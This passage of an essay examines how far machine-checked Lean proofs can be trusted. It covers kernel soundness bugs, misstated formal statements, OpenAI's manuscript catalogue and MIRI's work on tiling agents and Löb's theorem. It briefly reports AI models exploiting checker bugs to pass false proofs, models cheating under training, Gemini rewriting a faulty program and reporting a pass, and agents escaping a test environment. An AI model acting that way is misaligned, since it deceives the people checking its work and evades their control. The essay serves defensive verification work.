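Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested another explanation: several people now had access to models strong enough to find such bugs.

A judge could also have tested the disproof without a checker, by asking for the starting number and computing its sequence. Someone who can prove `False` can "prove" that any number they name never reaches 1, but the sequence has reached 1 from every starting number anyone has tried. A false claim that a program never halts would be harder to expose this way, because nobody would know when to expect it to halt.

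The bug also mattered outside mathematics. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned a security mailing list about it on 2 August. He had built a proof of 0 = 1 that was accepted by both Lean 4.31.0, with full checking turned on, and Lean's own program for replaying proofs. International standards for certifying security products and aircraft software give credit for formal proofs, so Brossard advised organisations that rely on Lean to recheck their old proofs with a repaired kernel. He added that the Lean project had no published security policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. He wrongly told users that no stable release contained the fix, which was in version 4.32.2, dated 28 July.

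### What the later searches found

Kumar's disproof led to a closer inspection of the kernel. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included the two July repairs and several new ones, which Lean's release notes sort by severity. One new repair concerns *universe levels*, the labels that mark how high a type stands in Lean's series of universes. The kernel sometimes failed to detect that a complicated label could refer to the lowest universe, which contains propositions. This bug could affect users of comparator unless they also ran an outside checker. Two other soundness bugs could not affect comparator users. The remaining changes closed a possible gap or added precautions where nobody had shown that a false proof could get through.

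Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. According to its release notes, adversarial testing with AI had found three more soundness issues in the kernel, all now fixed. Nested definitions had also needed more work. According to Lean's notes for an August test version, the kernel now rejects a definition if the new type appears in it with the wrong parameters. The kernel's checks could previously miss such appearances.

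Several of the year's faults got past checks that a reasonable judge might have thought sufficient:

| Fault | What failed to stop it | What stops it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported gap, from 2025 | Compiling, and searching for `sorry` | Axiom list | Still present six versions later |
| Malformed number, January | Axiom list, lean4checker, SafeVerify | Comparator | SafeVerify fixed within six hours |
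| Leftover variables, July | Official kernel, in one process with the author's code | Comparator | Version 4.32.1 |
| Unexamined parameter, July | Axiom list, replay, comparator, an older nanoda | Current nanoda | Fix submitted within an hour |
| Universe level, August | Comparator with the official kernel alone | nanoda | Version 4.33.0 |
| String function, September | Check marks in the editor | Axiom list | Three hours for the memory fault, five days for the rest |

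A judge who had run all the checks in the third column, with current versions of the programs, would have rejected every false proof of these kinds. Anyone who stopped after listing the axioms would have accepted Hanson's proof and Kumar's.

### How much confidence a second checker adds

If two checkers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. If each misses an accidental error once in a thousand cases, both will miss it about once in a million. This is a good reason to run several checkers on a proof that wasn't written to fool them.

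Multiplying the checkers' failure probabilities works for accidental errors, but not when someone searches for failures on purpose. If it takes a month of computing to find a usable bug in each of two checkers, the attacker needs about two months, plus the time to combine the bugs in a single proof. Combining them may be hard, since every part of the proof has to get past both checkers. Kumar's disproof shows that it is sometimes possible, because an attacker can put something that misleads one checker in a place that the other ignores.

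De Moura concludes in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That is right, but the result also depended on which versions were used. The proof was checked with a current version of Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated nanoda, and one week's updates made the difference between acceptance and rejection. A judge can therefore keep the exported proof and check it again with programs released after the author submitted it, because an attacker can't test a proof against checkers that don't exist yet. Frequent updates carry their own risk, since an attacker who can tamper with the site that distributes a checker can get a false proof accepted without finding a bug in the checker.

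Checkers with different names may also share code or ideas. According to the postmortem, lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developer had adapted the kernel's code for handling inductive types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, a page on a site that runs the same tests on many checkers, describes sonanoda as a modified copy of nanoda. The site also lists three versions of the official kernel separately. Running sonanoda, nanoda and all three kernel versions would give five results from two original programs.

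Shared tests are still useful, because a bug found in one checker becomes a test for the others. In one of them, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a proof defines the natural numbers with a faulty recursion rule. A checker's built-in arithmetic still gives correct answers for particular numbers, but reasoning about an unspecified number follows the faulty rule. This contradiction yields a proof of `False`. nanoda accepted the proof until its developer fixed the bug. nanoda and the official kernel now both reject it, while lean4lean declines to give a verdict.

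A checker with a complete correctness proof should not have bugs like the two that Kumar's disproof exploited, because both were programming errors, not flaws in Lean's theory. Nested inductive types are difficult here too, and are among the last parts of the theory that lean4lean's correctness proof has yet to cover.

### Whether the kernel should be smaller

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz episode has a lesson for designing such programs. He discussed it in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, and said he was not gloating. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he acknowledged that someone might find a monstrous new one the next day.

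Paulson asks why the kernel has to do so much. In Isabelle and HOL Light, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only a few functions in the kernel can create. Other code can offer inductive types and recursive functions, but it has to build them from simpler notions by calling the kernel's functions. A bug in that code makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long. Lean's kernel, by contrast, handles inductive types itself, so a bug in that complicated part can produce a proof of `False`. Paulson observes that the systems that seem to need everything in the kernel are those that keep each proof as an object, such as Lean and Rocq.

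In return, Lean's users get a stored proof that other people can export and check with a program they wrote themselves, such as nanoda. Lean's kernel can also run recursive functions directly, which makes some proofs much shorter. In their notice about the Collatz bug, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers, more testing and a more robust kernel, but they did not propose making the kernel smaller.

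The record supports Paulson on where the bugs are. The notes for version 4.33.0 describe two bugs as affecting comparator's users. These involve nested inductive types and universe levels, and HOL Light's kernel has neither. But a smaller kernel wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek's model, which used a fault in the interface, or Trail of Bits, which used one in compiled code. The number of known bugs also depends on how many people are looking, and in 2026 far more people and models were attacking Lean than HOL Light.

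The two approaches can be combined. Breitner has started a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms after Lean has created them. A verified checker for a simpler theory could then check the translations. If the project succeeds, Lean's users could keep their convenient definitions without trusting the part of the kernel that has caused so much trouble.

### Who checks the checker?

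Computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same events. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply that view to the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, 162 of them with Lean verification.

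Someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture showed that a compiler can insert behaviour that no inspection of a program's source code would reveal. A 2026 report by Juliet Meza of Apart Research is about attacks that get unverified code and false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. According to its title, language models that review proofs mostly miss these attacks.

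DeMillo and Lipton are right that machine-checked proofs still require trust, and the summer's bugs make the claim of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page hard to defend. But they are wrong to say that one must also trust the language model, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of how the model found it. They also say that nanoda missed the Collatz error because it shared blind spots with Lean's kernel, whereas de Moura's postmortem describes two unrelated bugs. The difference matters because, if the blind spots were shared, more checkers of the same kind would add almost nothing.

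DeMillo and Lipton's best argument is that if a single false lemma entered a library that thousands of other proofs use, all of them would become suspect, a danger they call a "Single Point of Collapse". Rechecking with a repaired kernel would remove the lemma, but only after someone had discovered the bug. The evidence doesn't justify their certainty that, with so many proofs, most flaws will go undetected. Gopinathan needed three days to find the bug behind the Collatz disproof, which was conspicuous because the problem is famous. An unremarkable false lemma might last much longer, and the bugs found so far can't show how many remain.

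They propose that AI companies choose one result and send someone to explain it to an audience of mathematicians. That test would have exposed the Collatz disproof within minutes, because the disproof contained no idea about the conjecture to explain. It would not have worked for the 22 million implications of the Equational Theories Project, where the volunteers relied on Lean because nobody could discuss every proof.

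### A bet on the next false proof

Brossard reports that after the Collatz bug, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening," and added that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. Two formal-methods specialists agree with him about the bugs but disagree about whether one will deceive experts, and have publicly bet $256 for charity on the outcome.

The bet is that, within a year of its announcement, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a subtle error in the formal statement.

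The specialist who expects this to happen argues that companies will train models against Lean because it clearly accepts or rejects every attempt, and that models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and he says it is unclear whether deliberate testing revealed them all or some turned up when a model cheated during training. His background in security has also taught him to expect attacks that nobody thought of.

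His opponent writes Lean extensions for a living and knows many ways to abuse them. He thinks an exploit of a kernel bug can deceive a checker more easily than it can deceive a suspicious expert with good tools. To pass comparator, the exploit has to appear in an exported file that contains only definitions, statements and proofs. Experts can load that file safely and examine it in many ways, and a trick that works against the kernel tends to fail elsewhere. For example, Lean reports an error if someone rewrites the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source text. A program could apply that test to every definition in a submission.

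The Collatz disproof took three days to explain, but it would probably not have won the bet, because people who examined it could tell it was a cheat before they understood how it worked. The optimist concedes that his case is weakest for long proofs. An expert can read a short file closely, but a model can write a hundred million lines and put the few that matter anywhere among them.

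## Whether the proved statement says what was meant

A proof can pass every checker, with no bug in any of them, and still be useless because its formal statement differs from the claim people meant to prove. Only a reader who understands both can find the difference.

### Why no kernel can catch a wrong statement

The kernel can't compare a statement with what its author meant, because the file it checks doesn't contain that information. A misstatement is usually a good statement of something else. In Lean, "For every n, n − 2n = 0" is a theorem about the natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at 0. It looks like a mistake, but a programmer who works with counters may want exactly that theorem.

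Tools that compare a submission with a trusted challenge file still depend on someone having written the challenge correctly. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recommends challenge files because they give everyone the same target, but warns that the target may be wrong. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow said that many people can study one formal version of a famous conjecture. For an ordinary theorem in a preprint, he thought the average referee would struggle to establish that the Lean version matches the text, even when the author is honest and helpful.

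### How formal statements go wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects misstatements from the problem sets for testing AI provers. Many come from small differences between Lean's conventions and those of ordinary mathematics.

A theorem is *vacuous* if its hypotheses contradict each other. It is then true whatever its conclusion is, but it never applies to anything. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite word, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" as "no number smaller than N is a period". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every word matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so 0 is always a period. No word meets the hypotheses, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines without reasoning about words. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the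 error.

Default values can also make a proved statement differ from what was meant. Every function in Lean returns a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0, and does the same for the square root of a negative number. This creates no contradiction, because the usual laws have conditions, such as x · (1/x) = 1 holding only when x is not 0. But it does make "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" a theorem. Suppose a specification requires a server's total delay, divided by its number of requests, to be at most five seconds. A server that never accepts a request would meet this requirement, because dividing by zero requests gives 0.

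A wrong type can turn a true claim into a false one. One problem asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t between 1 and 6. The answer is 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. If t is declared a natural number in Lean, 4 − 24 is 0, so the formula gives 180 and the formal statement is false.

A wrong range can also change what a statement means. If the Collatz conjecture is stated in Lean for every natural number, it includes 0, which stays at 0 forever and never reaches 1. A valid disproof then takes only a few lines, but it has no bearing on the real conjecture. Another problem assumes that, for every positive n, certain numbers attached to the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib lists no divisors for 0, so at n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. The assumption can therefore never hold, which makes the theorem vacuously true.

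The error may also be in a definition, where someone who reads only the theorem won't find it. One problem is to prove that, given 997 points in the plane, at least 1,991 points are midpoints of two of them. The first Lean definition of "midpoint" also counted each original point as the midpoint of itself and itself. The statement also allowed all 997 points to coincide, which made it false. Fixing only that would have made the theorem provable but too easy, because the original points would still have counted towards the total.

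A correct definition can also change between versions. The benchmark ProofNet originally spelled out what a "perfect set" is because Mathlib had no definition of one, while a later version uses Mathlib's own. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent.

A formal goal may be easier than the problem it is meant to state. A 1981 olympiad problem defines a fast-growing function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981). The Lean version requires only the rule that leads from each value f(4, y) to the next. Open problems have been misstated in this way too. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a list of Paul Erdős's problems, but the formulation was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed this until the system found a trivial proof.

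AI systems sometimes make this substitution themselves. Two formal-methods specialists gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. An AI asked to prove a program correct could likewise simplify it first, and the bugs may well be in the parts it removed.

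### How a small slip changes the logical form

The twin prime conjecture is that for every n, there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "for every n" and "above n", this Π2 conjecture becomes the Σ1 claim that there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime, and the example p = 3 is enough to prove it.

A safety claim becomes empty if its formal version replaces "every number of steps" with "some number of steps". The formal version then requires only that, for every input, there is some number of steps after which the program has not reached a bad state. Almost any program satisfies this, because it is not in a bad state after zero steps.

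Changing the order of quantifiers can also change what a statement means. A program halts on every input if, for each input, there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. If "there is a number of steps" comes before "for each input", one time limit has to work for all inputs. A program that reads its whole input before stopping would not meet that condition, although it always halts.

The judge should classify the formal statement, with its definitions expanded, rather than the English summary. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that a program, started on a given input, never reveals a password. That is a Π1 claim, so the judge needs to know only whether the system is consistent. But if the formal statement says that *there is* a step after which the program never reveals the password, it is a Σ2 claim, and a consistent system might prove it even though it is false. Even if it is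 true, the program may reveal the password before that step.

When Lean's `autoImplicit` setting is on, Lean may turn an undeclared name, such as a misspelled one, into a new variable. The statement still compiles, but it is now about every possible value of that variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the setting off so that Lean reports the undeclared name as an error.

### Defects in Lean benchmarks

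Their June 2026 study audited 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks. They wrote programs that look for risky operations in each statement. When one finds a division, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't 0, and warns only if the proof fails. Other programs look for outright faults, such as a small counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an added axiom, and can often certify them mechanically.

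| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings and faults | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F, one of seven versions | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Across all 13 versions (10,318 problems), the programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them certified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as error rates, because the versions overlap, one problem can produce several findings, and many warnings are harmless. Most of ProverBench's 208 certified faults are statements declared as axioms. Declaring a statement as an axiom makes it useless as a test, because a model can cite the axiom as its proof, but the statement may still be correct.

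In FormalMath, the certified faults affect at most about 2.5% of problems. The true share of misstatements could be much higher, because these programs can't detect a dropped goal or a definition of the wrong concept.

Misstated problems lowered some of the models' scores and raised others. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. But provers scored lower on a version of ProofNet with its overly weak statements repaired than on the original.

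Someone judging submitted proofs will mostly see the second kind of error, because an unprovable statement yields no proof to submit. This can make misstatements far more common among proved claims than among claims in general. Suppose an AI works on 1,000 hard conjectures, 20 of which were accidentally made trivial when they were translated into Lean. If it proves those 20 and 20 of the others, half of its proofs don't prove the intended conjecture, even though only 2% of the statements were wrong.

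Language models can help find errors in a formal statement, but they can't yet confirm that it says what was meant. On 92 labelled problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both using extra reasoning, detected 87% and 91% of the errors, but 70% and 76% of their error reports were false. They were worst at recognising that a Lean statement had mistranslated a clear specification. The study didn't test newer models, which may do better.

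### OpenAI's October catalogue

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 raise the same problem on a much larger scale. They form 372 families of related results, and the model that produced them had worked on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This roughly matches DeMillo and Lipton's count of 162 verified manuscripts if most families have one main result.

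When Kang and Kim consulted the catalogue of Lean proofs on 9 October, its review status was listed as unchecked, so OpenAI was not claiming that anyone had compared the formal statements with the manuscripts. One of the listed results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's proof, announced the following month, implies this result, but it doesn't show that the October file states it correctly.

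An earlier OpenAI release was easier to review. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes it as a set of ten results, with a catalogue that named twelve main Lean statements and the file containing each. Its review status was "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that AI agents read the statements. A few specialists could read twelve statements closely, but the October catalogue would need many more readers, from many fields.

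OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the revisions included corrected claims and clearer hypotheses. If any of those 14 has a Lean version, a reader needs to find out which wording of the claim it follows.

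Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried about the majority that had no Lean verification. Those are the right ones to check for faulty reasoning. People still need to read the formal statements of the verified ones to check that they say what was meant, especially since Hansen's team had already found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes write-up and Lean proof didn't correspond.

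Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, they suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI did not comment on this. If they are right, it may be hard to say what a correct formal statement would be. Readers can compare a formalised Erdős problem with what Erdős wrote, but when one model chooses the question, writes the manuscript and translates the claim into Lean, the manuscript is the only record of what was meant.

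Infobae's account of 29 November mentions no later review of the formal statements. Until one appears, a judge who wants to use a result from the catalogue should read its Lean statement as if nobody had read it before.

### How to read a formal statement

The best time to start checking that a statement says what was meant is before anyone has a proof, when no one is tempted to make the goal easier. One user of AI provers writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own.

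Reading a formal statement begins with expanding its definitions. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is a good one to practice on because it is short. In English, it reads: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The first exception removes the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The second exception is not in the usual wording. In ordinary mathematics ζ is undefined at 1, but Lean has to give it a value there, and the exception prevents this arbitrary value from affecting the claim.

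The reader still has to know that Lean's ζ is the right function. Its definition is long and indirect, but one can *prove expected consequences* instead of relying on reading it. Mathlib contains proofs that ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so someone who understands these two theorems can skip the definition.

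One way to check whether a specification says what was meant is to try to derive consequences it should have. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A reader might try to derive from it that the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The attempt fails because a program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification. The specification should also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

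*Testing small cases* catches many of the errors in the benchmarks. Useful tests include 0, 1, the empty list, and at least one example that satisfies all the hypotheses together. For the problem about periodic words, a natural example is the word that repeats aab forever. Anyone who tried to show that 3 is its minimal period, in the Lean version's sense, would get stuck at 0 and discover the mistake. Small tests are less useful when a statement concerns infinite objects that no program can evaluate.

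*Two people should formalize an important claim separately*, working from the same informal text, and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If they can't, the place where the attempt fails often shows how the versions differ. They should do this before either version has been proved, because any two theorems are trivially equivalent, and an equivalence that relies on their finished proofs is no evidence that they mean the same thing. Two people can still misread the text in the same way, and two copies of the same AI model are even more likely to.

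An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to repeat these steps. People may not notice that a statement is too weak until a strong prover proves it, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

### From the model to the machine

A claim about software can go wrong in one more way, because the proof concerns a mathematical model of the program and people rely on a machine. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

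1. *The checker is sound.* It accepts only genuine proofs in the theory.
2. *The theory is consistent.* Consistency is enough here because safety is a Π1 claim.
3. *The definitions are adequate.* The formal specification expresses what people mean by safety.
4. *The model is adequate.* The deployed system can do nothing that the model can't.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint, written and checked with the help of AI tools, but this part is simple enough for readers to assess. The first two conditions are themselves Π1 claims, so people can try to prove them in another system. The last two depend on comparing formal text with something outside it, which no proof can do.

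Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The tests had treated its package registry only as a way to fetch software, but the real registry could also send requests to other servers. If OpenAI had proved the environment safe under the tests' assumption, the proof would have been valid and the agents could still have escaped.

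According to Kang and Kim, mathematics has no such gap because mathematical objects like the zeta function are not deployed. They also say that many proofs can share the first three conditions, while the fourth arises separately for each system. This overstates how widely the third can be shared. Mathlib's definition of ζ works for every theorem about ζ, but a program's specification is often new, and someone has to read it as carefully as they read the model.

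Deciding how much of the machine to model is also hard. A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler, and even a proof about compiled code doesn't cover the chip. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change, which is impossible in most models of a computer. Modelling the chip's electrical behaviour would cover this case but make the formal statement much longer and harder to check. Another option is to leave the lower layers unspecified, so that the proof holds however they behave, but this works only if the claim doesn't depend on them. A proof that a controller keeps a reactor cool, for example, must assume something about how the reactor heats up, and only measurements can support that assumption.

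Programmers can avoid translating software into Lean by writing it in Lean, so that the proof is about the actual source code. The proof still doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime, and Gopinathan found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime used by a verified compression library. Most software is written in other languages, such as Python, and someone has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it.

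Testing is therefore still useful after a proof. Engineers who modelled GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a network, tested their model against the working code. A single difference in such a test shows that the model is wrong, though no number of matching results proves that the model and the code always agree. The comparison has to be repeated whenever the software, the compiler or the hardware changes, because the old proof applies only to the old model.

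## When one AI system accepts another's theorems without seeing the proofs

Someone who doubts a theorem can usually check the proof, but an AI system that designs its own replacement has to decide in advance whether to rely on theorems whose proofs it will never see. The replacement will prove theorems about situations that haven't arisen yet, and if the designer could work through all those proofs beforehand, it would hardly need the replacement.

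Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this kind of problem *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter agent will do. They say that an agent design *tiles* if an agent of that design can justify building another of the same design, so that the design can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

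### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that departs from its default action only if it has a valid proof, in a formal system T, that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the agent controls a chemical plant, and its default is to keep a certain valve shut. A second program, which nobody has to trust, suggests other actions and supplies a proof for each, which the agent checks as an ordinary proof checker would.

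The difficulty begins when the suggestion is to install a new version of the agent that follows the same rule but has a better source of suggestions. By reading the new version's code, the agent can prove that it will always take either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The agent then needs to conclude that the action actually is at least as good. A person who believes that T is sound takes this step without noticing it, but the agent acts only on what it can prove, so T has to prove the step. This requires uniform reflection for T, the principle that whatever T proves is true.

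Fallenstein and Soares concede that a real AI system won't reason about the physical world using formal logic alone. They still think self-improving systems will probably use proofs when they need very high confidence about their own code, and that similar problems will arise in systems that don't use proofs.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules out the step the agent needs. It applies to any formal system T that contains PA: *if T proves "if T proves C, then C", then T proves C.*

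The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves C, then C", and let V be T plus the axiom "C is false".

1. *V proves that T does not prove C.* If T proved C, then C would be true, which V's axiom denies.
2. *V proves that V is consistent.* If V were inconsistent, denying C would lead to a contradiction in T, so T would prove C. By step 1 it doesn't. V can reproduce this reasoning.
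3. *V is inconsistent*, by Gödel's theorem. So T proves C.

T can therefore prove "if T proves C, then C" only if it already proves C. When C is "0 = 1", this statement is equivalent to T's consistency, so Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's. If T proved the reflection principle that the agent needs, T would be inconsistent, and the agent could prove that opening the valve is always at least as good as keeping it shut. MIRI's researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

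The same theorem explains why an AI may be unable to use the conclusions of a theorem prover that displays only those conclusions. The AI learns that T proves C, but if it reasons in T and has no proof of C itself, it has no general way to infer C from "T proves C".

Löb's theorem is easy to misread. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets a puzzle in which a misreading leads to the conclusion that 2 = 1. The misreading is that C follows whenever "if PA proves C, then C" is *true*. PA does not prove 2 = 1, so "if PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" is true, and 2 = 1 would follow. But Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* the conditional statement. People can therefore consistently believe that PA is sound, as long as they don't expect PA to prove it.

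### Trusting a weaker system

The agent could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let Z₀ be ZFC, and let each later system be the previous one plus uniform reflection for it. An agent that uses Z₇ can prove that the theorems of Z₆ are true, so it can justify building a successor that uses Z₆. All these systems are consistent if ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal is.

After seven replacements, however, the agent reasons in ZFC alone and cannot justify another replacement by the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares consider this solution unsatisfactory. It may be good enough for a person who builds one AI system and never lets it build another, because the person only has to believe a little more than the AI can prove. But an agent that has to keep replacing itself indefinitely needs an infinite sequence of systems, each trusting the next.

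### An infinite sequence that is consistent but unsound

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented such a sequence in 2013, in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A program can check ψ(n) for any particular n. One can then define the sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on by

Sₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Sₙ₊₁ is sound),

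where "is sound" stands for uniform reflection, with one axiom for each formula φ. The definition may look circular, because each system refers to the next. But a single program can print the axioms of Sₙ for any n, and the axioms can refer to that program without running it.

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and Sₙ can confirm each case by calculation. Sₙ therefore proves that every theorem of Sₙ₊₁ is true. All the systems are also consistent, by an argument given below for a similar sequence.

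Each Sₙ is unsound, though, because it proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see this, let Rₙ be Sₙ plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent".

1. *Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ is consistent.* If Rₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent. Rₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is sound, so ZFC would be inconsistent, contrary to the axiom of Rₙ.
2. *PA proves that step 1 holds for every n.* The argument is the same each time, and because Rₙ has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, it doesn't need a separate calculation to confirm ψ(n).
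3. *PA plus "some Rₙ is consistent" proves its own consistency.* Take a consistent Rₙ. By step 1, it proves that Rₙ₊₁ is consistent, and therefore that some system in the sequence is. It also contains PA. So PA plus "some Rₙ is consistent" is part of what a consistent system proves, and must be consistent too.
4. *No Rₙ is consistent.* By Gödel's second theorem, the system in step 3 is inconsistent, so PA proves that every Rₙ is inconsistent. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to Sₙ thus creates a contradiction, which means that Sₙ proves ZFC inconsistent.

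This theorem of Sₙ is the Σ1 claim that the search for a contradiction in ZFC halts, which is false if ZFC is consistent. The systems then have the same fault as PA plus "PA is inconsistent", but it comes from each system's trust in the next rather than from a false halting claim that somebody added as an axiom.

### The repair by Fallenstein and Christiano

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence without this fault, which Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes. They kept ψ and replaced soundness with consistency:

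Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

where Con(Tₙ₊₁) is the statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Again Tₙ confirms ψ(n) by calculation, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, so is every Tₙ:

1. *ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.* Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ is trivially true and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. The system before it, Tₙ₋₁, amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent". The one before that adds to PA the consistency of Tₙ₋₁, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these systems are consistent.
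2. *T₀ is consistent.* If it were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm this by a finite calculation. By step 1, ZFC would then prove that ZFC is consistent, which a consistent ZFC cannot do.
3. *The later systems are consistent.* T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that too and contradict itself. The same argument takes us from T₁ to T₂, and so on.

Tₙ is also sound, because all its axioms are true. The axioms of PA are true, and the only axiom Tₙ adds is that if ψ(n) holds, Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The same argument fails for Sₙ, because its added axiom is that Sₙ₊₁ is sound, which doesn't follow from the consistency of Sₙ₊₁.

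The proof that the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff systems are unsound also fails for the new ones, because step 1 no longer holds. Tₙ plus "ZFC is consistent" proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But a consistent system might still prove the false claim that ZFC is inconsistent, so Tₙ does not prove that "ZFC is consistent" can be added to Tₙ₊₁ without contradiction.

Tₙ is sound, but it proves less about its successor. It proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and PA proves that any consistent theory containing PA has only true Π1 theorems, so Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. It can't prove the same for Σ1 theorems, because that would mean proving that Tₙ₊₁, and therefore PA, is 1-consistent. Tₙ adds only a true Π1 axiom to PA, and even adding every true Π1 sentence to PA would not let it prove that PA is 1-consistent.

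The systems get weaker along the sequence, because Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. But they don't run out of strength as Z₇, Z₆ and so on do. Logicians measure a system's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so, as Fallenstein points out, all the systems from some point onwards must have the same ordinal. He conjectures that every Tₙ has the same ordinal as PA.

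A judge who distrusts ZFC can use a variant in which ψ(n) states that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀. To believe that these systems are consistent, the judge only needs to believe that starting with PA and repeatedly adding an axiom stating that the current system is consistent never leads to a contradiction.

### Why this is enough to prevent a disaster

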